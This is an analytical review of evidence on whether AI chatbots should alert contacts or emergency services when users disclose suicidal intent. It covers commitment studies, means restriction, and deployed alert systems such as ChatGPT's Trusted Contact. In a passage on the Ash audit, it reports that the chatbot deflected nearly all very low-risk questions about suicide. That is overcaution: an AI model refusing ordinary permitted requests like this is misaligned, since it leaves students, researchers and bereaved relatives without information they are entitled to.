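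Freddie deBoer, a writer who believes forced treatment saved his own life, makes the most detailed case against the study in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He points out that serious mental illness was much more common among the hospitalised patients than among those released. That would be a serious flaw if the researchers had compared those two groups, but they compared the patients of stricter doctors with the patients of more lenient ones.

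His doubts about random assignment are harder to dismiss. Strict doctors might work the shifts when the sickest patients arrive, or staff might steer difficult cases to certain colleagues. An emergency department worker who commented on his article said that doctors elsewhere chose their own patients, with some asking for psychiatric cases and others avoiding them. Emanuel and colleagues had tested for this and found that patients' recorded characteristics, such as age, earlier emergency visits and the reason for referral, helped to predict who went to hospital but not which doctor they saw. The test can't detect differences that nobody recorded, such as how agitated a patient was.

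DeBoer also objects that doctors affect patients in ways other than deciding whether to release them. Emanuel and colleagues answer that different doctors treat patients once they reach the psychiatric ward. This is less reassuring about the patients who go home, because a doctor who releases more people may also be better at calming them or arranging follow-up. The calculation would then wrongly credit the benefits of those skills to the release.

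The biggest weakness is the small number of deaths. Within three months, about 15 of the 3,721 people whom doctors released (0.4%) died by suicide or overdose. With so few deaths, the result depends on technical choices. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a methods guide for studies of this kind, recommends an estimator called UJIVE, which avoids a bias that arises when a study has many decision-makers. When Emanuel and colleagues used a UJIVE instrument as a check, the estimated rise in deaths shrank to 0.6 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The confidence interval included a reduction in risk of about a third. Counting deaths whether or not the patient had first faced a criminal charge gave an estimated rise of 0.7 points, also not significant.

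Every version of the three-month estimate still pointed towards more deaths, with increases of 0.5 to 1.6 points. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that hospitalisation protects judgement-call patients, but weaker evidence that it doubles their risk. It is a working paper about one county. In reply to a reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, the researchers agreed that effects almost certainly vary between places. They also said they had too few cases to compare subgroups and did not know exactly when patients left hospital.

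### Clear-cut cases

Comparing doctors can't reveal how hospitalisation affects patients whom every doctor would hospitalise or every doctor would send home. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"*, Emanuel and colleagues warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good. A plain comparison of all hospitalised and released patients showed no significant difference in deaths. This could be because the benefit in clear-cut cases cancels out the harm in judgement calls, but there are other possible explanations.

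Borderline patients, whose hospitalisation is a judgement call, also differ from place to place. Doctors in Allegheny County hospitalised 78% of the people they assessed. Where doctors hospitalise far fewer, the borderline patients are probably in more danger and might benefit from being hospitalised.

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab first suspected that the study had a hidden flaw, but he accepted its findings after asking one of the researchers about the methods. In *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, he concludes that doctors should release a patient whenever colleagues could reasonably disagree about detaining her. He says American clinicians learn to do the opposite, partly because a hospital can be sued if a released patient dies but not if a patient loses her job because she was detained. Doctors could well disagree about the woman in the running case,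 since she has mentioned tonight but no plan. If she had already seriously hurt herself, few would send her home.

### Which suicidal patients does hospital help?

Ross, Bossarte and colleagues (2024) studied that question directly in a much larger sample of 196,610 visits to emergency and urgent care by US veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. Their paper, *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*, covers voluntary and involuntary hospitalisation together. Doctors hospitalised the patient after 71.5% of the visits. The researchers used machine learning to compare those patients with similar patients who were not hospitalised.

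Overall, about 12% of patients attempted suicide within 12 months whether or not they were hospitalised, but the results differed widely between groups. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, the risk was 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower for those who were hospitalised, depending on their diagnosis. If hospitalisation caused the whole difference, one fewer patient made an attempt for every 10 to 15 hospitalised. Most patients whose last attempt was two to seven days earlier, or who had only suicidal thoughts, showed no benefit.

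The team then estimated the effect for each individual. Hospitalisation appeared to lower the risk for 28% of patients and raise it for 24%. U.S. Medicine's *No Benefit from Hospital Stay for Some Suicidal Veterans* reports that using these estimates to decide whom to admit was projected to reduce attempts by 16% and hospitalisations by 13%. Kessler and colleagues had pointed out that the patients at highest risk are not necessarily the ones whom treatment helps most. Choosing whom to treat by predicted benefit may therefore work better than choosing by predicted risk.

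The projection needs to be tested in a trial before anyone relies on it. Doctors may have hospitalised patients for reasons missing from the records, and HMP Global Learning Network's *Hospitalization Following Suicide Attempt May Benefit Some* lists this confounding among seven limitations the researchers acknowledge. If doctors hospitalised patients who were in more danger than their records suggested, hospital would look less helpful than it was. Still, an agent can easily ask whether someone has hurt herself today, and her answer may be as useful for judging whether hospital would help as for judging how much danger she is in.

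### The danger after discharge

*Beyond risk* cites a meta-analysis in which the suicide rate in the first three months after leaving a psychiatric hospital was about 100 times the global average, and about 200 times for patients who had been admitted with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt. Hospitals admit people because they are in crisis, so these figures by themselves can't show whether a hospital stay raises the risk. A fair comparison would be with equally distressed people who stayed at home.

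Hospitalization could still contribute to the risk of suicide after discharge. On the day they leave, patients lose both the structure of the ward and contact with its staff, often before outpatient care begins. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* adds that a stay can be traumatic and stigmatising, and can cut patients off from the friends and relatives who usually support them. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study by Jordan and McNiel (2020), in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards. This may be because the coercion harmed them, or because sicker patients are more likely to resist admission.

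National closures of psychiatric beds are also a kind of natural experiment. According to *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden*, early Danish and Swedish studies found that suicide rose as beds closed. Two Finnish studies found no such rise, and one from Hong Kong found no overall link between bed numbers and suicide.

### Stopping an attempt

The best evidence for imposing help comes from a much briefer intervention. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people whom others had physically stopped from attempting suicide at a well-known site in California, some as early as the 1930s. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Most people who seem determined to die at one moment evidently do not go on to die by suicide.

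The other 6% is still a large share, since fewer than 0.5% of the general population would die by suicide in thirty years at the US rate of 0.015% a year. Seiden's result is similar to that of a 2002 review by David Owens and colleagues, who found that about 7% of people treated in hospital for self-harm had died by suicide after more than nine years.

Seiden had no comparison group of similar people whom nobody stopped, so *e* depends on how many of those stopped would otherwise have died that day. Suppose only one in five would have, and that 6% of everyone who survived the day later died by suicide. Then about 25% would eventually have died by suicide without intervention, compared with 6% with it, so *e* would be about 76%. The true figure may be lower if the people who were stopped were less determined than those who died.

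An agent can't physically restrain anyone, but it can ask the woman to move away from anything she might use to hurt herself, or to let someone else keep it for the night. She can do either without telling anyone why.

### Do people simply try again elsewhere?

Studies of restricted access to means test the same idea on whole populations. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain replaced a poisonous household fuel with a safer one for reasons unrelated to suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) found that yearly suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. The old fuel had accounted for just over 40% of suicides, and the total fell by 35%. Most people who would have used the fuel apparently did not turn to other means, though some may have.

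The Israeli army provides a sharper test because its 2006 policy change affected only weekends, when it stopped many soldiers from taking their weapons home. Gad Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that suicides fell by about 40%, mostly at weekends. Weekday suicides did not change significantly, so soldiers do not seem to have simply postponed suicide until the week.

Jane Pirkis and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of places where suicides are frequent and compared three kinds of measure.

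| Measure | Fall in suicides at the site |
|---|---|
| Restricting access to means | 91% |
| Encouraging people to seek help, for example with signs and crisis telephones | 51% |
| Making it likelier that someone steps in, for example with patrols or cameras | 47% |

Sites often combined these measures, so their separate effects are uncertain. Some people did go elsewhere. In an earlier meta-analysis of physical barriers, Pirkis and colleagues (2013) found that suicides fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at nearby sites. Far fewer people had died at the nearby sites to begin with, so suicides by the same means across the cities still fell by 28%.

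These measures protect people without identifying them, including those who have told nobody they are suicidal, and a barrier places almost no burden on everyone else. Its success therefore doesn't show that sending police to a particular person's home would work as well, but it does suggest that keeping someone safe for a short period can save her life in the long term.

### Sending emergency services without consent

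Crisis lines have the most experience with the decision an agent would face. The US government's mental health agency says that fewer than 2% of calls to the national 988 line involve emergency services, with or without the caller's agreement, which is still up to 20,000 dispatches per million calls.

Counsellors send emergency services without the caller's agreement much more often when they judge the danger to be imminent. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) analysed counsellors' reports on 491 such calls to eight American centres. Even in this group, counsellors got callers to help keep themselves safe on about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on about a quarter. The reports did not cover whether the callers survived in the following weeks.

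How quickly people act on suicidal thoughts limits what a dispatch can achieve. When Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of that attempt and making it. Emergency services will often arrive too late for people who act this quickly. If someone tells an agent in the evening what she may do later that night, officers have more time to reach her and the agent has more time to keep talking.

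The harms of intervention are as poorly measured as the benefits. The *Washington Post* recorded about a thousand fatal police shootings a year in the United States, and roughly one in five of the people killed had a known mental illness. To estimate how often a *welfare check* (a visit by police to see whether someone is safe) ends in a fatal shooting, we would also need to know how many checks police make and how many of the shootings began with one. A count of deaths also leaves out injuries, handcuffing in front of neighbours and hospital bills.

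An agent that calls for help is in a similar position to a relative who asks Allegheny County to have someone assessed. Emanuel and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of approving these requests, using the fact that approval rates range from 73% to 95% depending on which staff member takes the call. They estimated that approval increased deaths by 0.6 percentage points, but the interval ran from a decrease of over 2 points to an increase of over 3, too wide to show whether approval raises or lowers deaths.

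Whether sending emergency services saves lives overall depends partly on how many of the users were about to make a fatal attempt. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent sends them to 1,000 users, and officers reach half of those about to make a fatal attempt in time to save them. Suppose doctors also hospitalise 300 of the others as judgement calls, and this raises each one's risk of death by 1 percentage point, as in Allegheny County. Hospitalisation then causes three deaths. If 20 of the 1,000 users were about to make a fatal attempt, the policy saves ten people. If only four were, it saves two and causes more deaths than it prevents. The calculation leaves out violence during the visits and users who stay silent because they fear a visit.

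Changes in police policy could provide better evidence. Since 2023, forces in England and Wales have been adopting Right Care, Right Person, a policy under which officers attend health and welfare calls mainly when there is a crime or an immediate risk of death or serious harm. Forces started at different times, so researchers could compare suicides in areas that had adopted the policy with those in areas that had not. Because officers still attend the most urgent calls, the comparison would measure the value of visits in less clear-cut cases.

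Crisis lines could copy the Allegheny study more closely. If calls go to whichever counsellor is free, and some counsellors send emergency services more readily than others, a line could compare what later happens to each counsellor's callers. It would need permission to link calls to hospital and death records, and enough calls that the result doesn't depend on just 15 deaths.

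## Deployment records: what detection and alert systems have done

OpenAI, Meta and the makers of school software scan what people write for signs of suicide risk, and some of them alert other people. These companies have published some figures on how often users disclose suicidal plans and a few on how often the software is wrong, but almost nothing on whether alerts make anyone safer, which their records could also show.

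### How many users disclose a plan or intent

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because the first counts users and the second counts messages, including those that only hint at suicidal thoughts or express them without a plan.

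ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that OpenAI told the BBC the number was more than a million.

OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates might change materially. To catch a useful share of such rare conversations, its system has to accept some false positives, and even a tiny rate of them can greatly change the estimate. Suppose 0.15% was the raw share of users a detector flagged, and the detector caught 80% of real cases. The true share would be 0.19% if it never flagged anyone wrongly, but only 0.06% if it wrongly flagged one user in a thousand. OpenAI did not publish its error rates or explain whether it had corrected for them.

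OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer share than 0.15%. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update the share. Multiplying the old share by the new total would not give a measured count, because the users, the model and the detection methods may all have changed.

Even an exact share would only measure how often ChatGPT faces the decision. It would not give *p*, because nobody outside the company knows how many of those users later hurt themselves. The follow-up study sketched earlier needs 300,000 nights of conversation, which ChatGPT would collect in about two days at 1.2 million such users a week.

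OpenAI measured the quality of ChatGPT's replies by having clinicians compare answers to difficult self-harm and suicide conversations. They found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. But across all the mental health topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Better replies may well help people, but these ratings can't establish that they did.

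OpenAI has since tried to improve detection by looking at more than one conversation. A user might mention a plan on Monday, then on Thursday ask a question that looks harmless by itself. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In internal tests spanning several conversations, safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could inflate *p* for someone who was never in danger. Even when the summary is accurate, the company is keeping a record of something the user may have hoped to leave behind.

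### Trusted Contact, step by step

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name someone for ChatGPT to alert. Suppose the woman in the running case named her brother in March 2027, and that tonight she tells ChatGPT she is thinking of ending her life.

She opts in by entering her brother's name and email address in her settings and ticking a consent box. Her advance consent lowers *c*. But each account can have only one trusted contact (OpenAI, *Adding and managing a trusted contact*), so nobody else gets the message. If her brother is asleep or abroad, *e* may be close to zero.

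Her brother has a week to accept the invitation, and the feature doesn't work until he accepts. Requiring his acceptance should raise *e*, since he will know what an alert means and will have agreed to respond. But it also makes the feature a poor fit for someone who first thinks of it in a crisis. Even correcting his phone number means removing him, inviting him again and waiting for him to accept.

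**Software flags the conversation** when it detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. The system estimates *p* at this step, at least roughly, but OpenAI has not published the detector's sensitivity or specificity.

**ChatGPT warns her.** It tells her that it may notify her brother and suggests ways she could start the conversation with him herself. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that if a user gets no warning, nobody reviews the conversation and the contact gets no alert. The warning reduces *c* because the company isn't acting behind her back, and it gives her the chance to talk to him herself, which is gentler and might work just as well. But it may also frighten her into saying less. She can remove her brother at any time, though he will be notified. OpenAI has not said whether removing him after the warning would stop the alert.

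A trained reviewer decides whether the concern is serious enough to notify him. Review should raise the share of alerts that are correct (the PPV), because a person can dismiss song lyrics or a misunderstood joke. It also means a stranger reads what she wrote, even if no alert is sent.

OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour. In phone surveys by Coppersmith and colleagues, severe suicidal desire lasted only 1.4 hours on average, so an hour's wait could take up most of such a period and reduce *e*.

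The hour also limits how many conversations OpenAI can review. Spending five minutes on each of 1.2 million users a week would take 100,000 hours, or about 2,500 people working full-time. The company describes its team as small, so it can review only a small fraction of the users in its 2025 estimate.

Her brother gets a short message that, according to Engadget, says she "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages him to check in. He can open a fuller explanation that she discussed suicide, but he never sees the conversation. Withholding it protects her privacy and lowers *c*, but he also doesn't learn that she said "tonight", so he might reasonably decide to ring her in the morning. Adding a sentence about urgency could raise *e* considerably without revealing much else.

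OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask the user directly about suicide, respect her wish not to talk if he believes she can stay safe, and call emergency services if she may be in immediate danger. An alert to a chosen contact can therefore lead to police coming to her home. The contact, who knows her and can call her first, would make that decision, but the chance of a police visit is still part of the burden *c*.

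### Finding the feature

An alert system can't protect people who don't know it exists. A producer who had never used ChatGPT set up an account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), and the app did not mention Trusted Contact, its alert feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot replied that she might be thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until a reporter corrected it. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a notice about it either.

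The test was informal, and the producer had started a voice conversation, where Trusted Contact does not work. That may partly explain the chatbot's first answer. OpenAI told NPR that it is working on a voice version and that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing and seems distressed. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thought Trusted Contact should ideally be offered to everyone before an emergency.

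Waiting until someone is distressed to name a contact creates a delay, because the contact still has to accept. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously suicidal often believe they are a burden on others. If they don't name anyone for that reason, the people in most danger will be the least likely to have a contact.

Low uptake would limit the benefit even if every alert worked well. Suppose one in twenty users in danger had a contact who had accepted the role, and the detector and reviewers together caught half of those cases. Alerts would go out for 2.5% of the users in danger. If each alert cut the user's risk by 20%, total harm would fall by only 0.5%.

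OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It has not published how many alerts it has sent, how many were false alarms, how many flags its reviewers dismissed, or how often they met the one-hour target. It also has not reported how contacts responded or what happened to the users afterwards. Without this information, nobody outside the company can estimate *e* or *c* for the closest existing equivalent to an agent messaging the woman's brother.

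### Alerts to parents, and calls to emergency services

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025, before it introduced Trusted Contact for adults. The alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. As with Trusted Contact, a trained person reviews a serious self-harm concern before anyone gets a message, and the message does not include the conversation. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says parents may now also get alerts about signs of disordered eating.

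Teenagers have less control than adults. They agree to link their account with a parent's, but many will have only one or two parents to choose from, and one of those parents may be the reason for their distress. Either the teenager or the parent can end the link at any time, but the parent gets a notification if the teenager ends it. Adults receive a warning before an alert is sent, but OpenAI describes no such warning for teenagers.

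OpenAI wrote that it was better to alert a parent when there might be no real danger than to stay silent. That amounts to choosing a low threshold, which makes sense if a needless alert leads only to an awkward conversation. But *c* is far higher for a teenager whose parent responds with anger or punishment, and *e* may be negative. Alerts were also slow, at least initially. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that parents could expect an alert hours after the software flagged a conversation.

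In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. Requiring several searches should reduce false alarms from curiosity or a school project. But a search reveals much less than a conversation, and there is no chance to ask the user what she meant. Meta said it was also planning alerts about teenagers' conversations with its AI.

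Neither company has published figures on whether these alerts reduce self-harm. OpenAI reported only "encouraging engagement" with its parental controls.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person is seriously discussing suicide and the company can't reach the parents. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported in late 2025 that the company had no final policy on which authorities it would contact or at what threshold. OpenAI currently tells parents and trusted contacts to call emergency services themselves if they fear immediate danger, and warns users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. It has published no rule for when its own staff would call emergency services for an adult at risk of self-harm.

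### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The most detailed public record comes from a smaller product, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot, Ash. The model that talks to the user can recommend a crisis line, while a classifier independently reads the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. Another language model, the "judge", checked each conversation four times for suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. In September, one positive reading out of four was enough for review, but this produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so the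 researchers required three in December.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians found no suicidal ideation or self-injury | 231 | 33 |
| Clinicians confirmed it | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but the user got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

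Among the conversations the judge flagged, the classifier caught 456 and missed 80 that clinicians considered real cases. Even if all 456 were also real, it would have caught only 85% of the real cases in that group. The conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations, which is a good argument for having two independent safeguards.

False alarms depended heavily on the threshold. Clinicians dismissed 84% of the conversations they reviewed in September and 49% in December. Both figures cover only cases where the judge and the classifier disagreed, which are probably harder than average.

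To check for cases the whole process might have missed, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's results. They found six real cases. At the December threshold, the judge had flagged all six and wrongly flagged five others, so its specificity was 99.2% and its PPV was 54.5%. Nelson and colleagues had projected a PPV of 56% for Verily's filter at the same specificity if 1% of messages described a crisis. The match gives some support to their calculation, but with only 11 flags, the true PPV could easily be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

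The same caution applies to missed cases. Six out of six is a sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% interval goes down to 54%. Ash gave crisis resources in all six conversations, and Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that it failed to do so in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. Since only 1% of the sample contained suicidal ideation or self-injury, that upper limit could still mean Ash failed to give resources in about half of those conversations.

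The headline failure rate of 0.38% is the three failures divided by all 800 conversations the judge flagged, many of which contained no real risk. Dividing instead by the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed gives 3.8%. Both calculations are correct, but the second better measures how often the backup fails.

### How real conversations differed from simulations

Stamatis and colleagues also ran Ash and six general-purpose models through four published tests. Every model scored nearly 100% on two of the tests, which were too easy to show differences between the models. On a third, which used prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Ash gave potentially harmful answers to 0.4% of the self-harm and suicide prompts, compared with 12% for GPT-5 and 29% for GPT-5.2.

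The fourth test, which used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk, suggests one reason for Ash's low figure. The three GPT-5 models always gave direct answers to very low-risk questions, such as requests for national statistics, but Ash did so only about 5% of the time. A chatbot that deflects nearly every question about suicide will rarely say anything dangerous, but it will also frustrate students, researchers and bereaved relatives, which a count of harmful answers doesn't measure.

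Real users' messages were also less explicit than the test prompts, often referring to self-harm indirectly. The conversational model sometimes detected from context what the classifier had missed. The audit and the tests are not fully comparable, however, because the tests used the conversational model alone, while real users had both safeguards.

Not all of the three failures were clearly bad conversations. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to self-harm at the end. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but did not give a crisis line until two sessions later. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning any resources, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had gone. The audit counted this conversation as a failure, but it would have counted one as a success if Ash had given a phone number and the user had ignored it.

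The audit is therefore good evidence about detection but weak evidence about *e*. Nobody knows how many of the users who received a phone number called it. Four of the six researchers also worked for Slingshot AI, and users who share their conversations for research may be more trusting than those who don't.

### False alarms and imposed checks in older systems

Social networks and schools have been sending people to check on users for much longer. Facebook began using software in 2017 to find posts that suggested an immediate risk of suicide. Human reviewers read the flagged posts and could call local emergency services. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year.

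That number can't show whether the calls helped, because it doesn't separate people who were in danger from people who were not. Natasha Singer reported in the *New York Times* in December 2018 that Facebook did not track the outcomes of its calls to the police, for privacy reasons. She described a woman in Ohio who had posted that she was walking home to kill herself, but who denied having suicidal thoughts when an officer found her. He still thought she might hurt herself and told her she had to go to the hospital, either voluntarily or in police custody. She may have been hiding her intentions, or the danger may have passed. Either way, Facebook's count of people reached would not distinguish her case from one in which a call saved a life.

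Schools can provide better figures because many are subject to public records laws. Gaggle sells software that scans students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had alerted staff to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 alerts about homework.

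The Lawrence figures cover every kind of alert, so the share of suicide alerts judged to be non-issues could be higher or lower. Officials may also have dismissed alerts about students who were in fact at risk. Still, staff had to read hundreds of private documents that gave them no reason for concern. Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND interviewed school staff for a 2023 report, and some said such software had identified at-risk students they would otherwise have missed. The researchers found almost no evidence on how accurate the software was or whether it reduced suicide.

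Alerts can also lead to compulsory assessment. The Associated Press reported that schools in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary examinations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that allows people to be held for psychiatric assessment. Some of these students may have been in grave danger, but these figures don't show how many the examinations helped.

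The Polk County figure suggests that an agent's mild action can lead to a much more burdensome one. In the illustrative numbers used earlier, alerting a contact has a burden of 2 and sending emergency services has a burden of 20. If one alert in seven led to an intervention with a burden of 20, the alert's expected burden would rise from 2 to about 4.9. With *e* still at 0.2, the threshold would rise from 1% to about 2.4%. A brother is probably less likely than a school to set off an involuntary examination, but the company sending the alerts needs to find out how often they lead to one.

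### What the law requires companies to report

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and exempts products such as customer service bots. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

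The version of the law that California enacted does not require companies to notify parents or authorities, although ConsumerAffairs reported that it does in some cases. An operator can comply by showing the user a phone number, without alerting anyone.

From July 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and states how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. They do not have to report how many referrals were false alarms, how many users contacted a crisis service or how many later hurt themselves.

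A count of referrals is hard to interpret on its own. If a company's total doubles, it may have more users in danger, a better detector or a lower threshold. A company could also increase its total by repeating the same hotline number to users who have already declined it. In scripted conversations run by Nepal and colleagues, some chatbots did this ten times in a row.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services. It does not require regular reports on referrals or outcomes.

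A draft rule that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went much further. If a user explicitly stated an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, a person would have had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The user's statement alone would have triggered this, however unlikely the contact was to help. The rule would have required contacting the woman's brother even if she had just said she was afraid of him, unless she had someone else on file.

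## Surveys and individual cases: what users want and what went wrong

A policy on alerts is only useful if people with suicidal thoughts keep confiding in the chatbot, so it matters why they confide and what they want from it. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Of these, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in that year. The researchers based the survey questions on themes they had found in Reddit posts about using AI while in distress.

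Most of the participants were already getting care, with 71% in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. They gave these reasons for turning to AI:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
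| Did not think the problem was serious enough | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

One participant feared that nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. A crisis line does not address that fear, but an agent that asked about it could help the participant plan his care.

If the woman in the running case is keeping quiet to spare her brother, an alert would do what she is trying to avoid. But she may be wrong about how he would feel. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them, though none were in a suicidal crisis. The agent could ask what she thinks he would say and offer to help her write to him.

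Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, heard similar reasons from 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. Some could not reach a professional and others feared being a burden. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who thought human contact was essential in a crisis. Ajmani and colleagues concluded that a chatbot should make the user more prepared to take a positive step, such as calling someone, while talking her down from any harmful one.

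### What users value, and how they want a crisis handled

Three-quarters of the participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues often found their conversations with AI helpful, and only 3% often found them harmful. They rated seven qualities of a chatbot's replies, placing honesty about its limits first, openness about the limits of privacy second and emotional warmth last. An agent that promises to tell no one and then alerts a contact would lack the two qualities they rated highest.

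People with past-year suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as other respondents but more harm. Two-thirds of those with active suicidal thoughts said a chatbot had at some point encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of the rest. The survey can't show whether the chatbots made these people worse or whether people in more distress have conversations that go wrong more often.

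Participants also ranked six replies to a user who says she is thinking about killing herself and partly wants to. They most preferred acknowledging what she said and then showing crisis resources. They disagreed most about immediately connecting her to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

The researchers calculated how much higher each person ranked the three replies that led with resources or a human than the three that kept the conversation going. The average gap was 1.30 places among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among people with such thoughts, and 0.07 among people with two or more signs of high risk. The people most likely to face an intervention were therefore the least keen on one, though they were roughly neutral rather than opposed. However, two of the three "resource" replies only displayed information, and none of the six replies involved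 alerting a relative or sending the police.

Users who said a chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% interval 1.34–3.49). Suggestions of professional help had no clear link with contacting a professional (1.09, 0.66–1.86). But people who have friends to call may get more suggestions to call them, so a trial would have to test whether the suggestions make a difference.

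Some people at risk do want a way to involve others. In focus groups that the psychologist Ursula Whiteside described to NPR, members of peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts or past attempts liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. These people had already opened up to others, so they may be more comfortable with the idea than someone who has never told anyone.

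### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts. The share who had ever hidden those thoughts from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

Fear of hospitalisation is a common reason therapy clients hide suicidal thoughts. Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, asked 107 clients who had hidden such thoughts from their therapists to explain why in their own words. Of these, 73% mentioned practical consequences and 52% mentioned involuntary hospitalisation. Nine of the 56 who feared hospitalisation also thought they were at low risk, so the fear can keep people from speaking up even when few therapists would try to detain them. When Blanchard asked some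 of the clients what would help them be more honest, nearly half wanted the threat of hospitalisation reduced or controlled, and many wanted to know what would trigger it.

Other studies give more weight to shame and distress. Peterkin and colleagues recorded "negative internal experiences" as the most common kind of reason, at 35.6%. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports that in two American samples, 37% to 38% of people who had been suicidal had withheld it from a clinician. More than 70% of people who had withheld suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault gave embarrassment as a reason. Promising never to call the police would therefore not persuade everyone to speak.

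People may tell a chatbot things they won't tell a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. If users stop telling the chatbot about such thoughts, nobody else might know about them.

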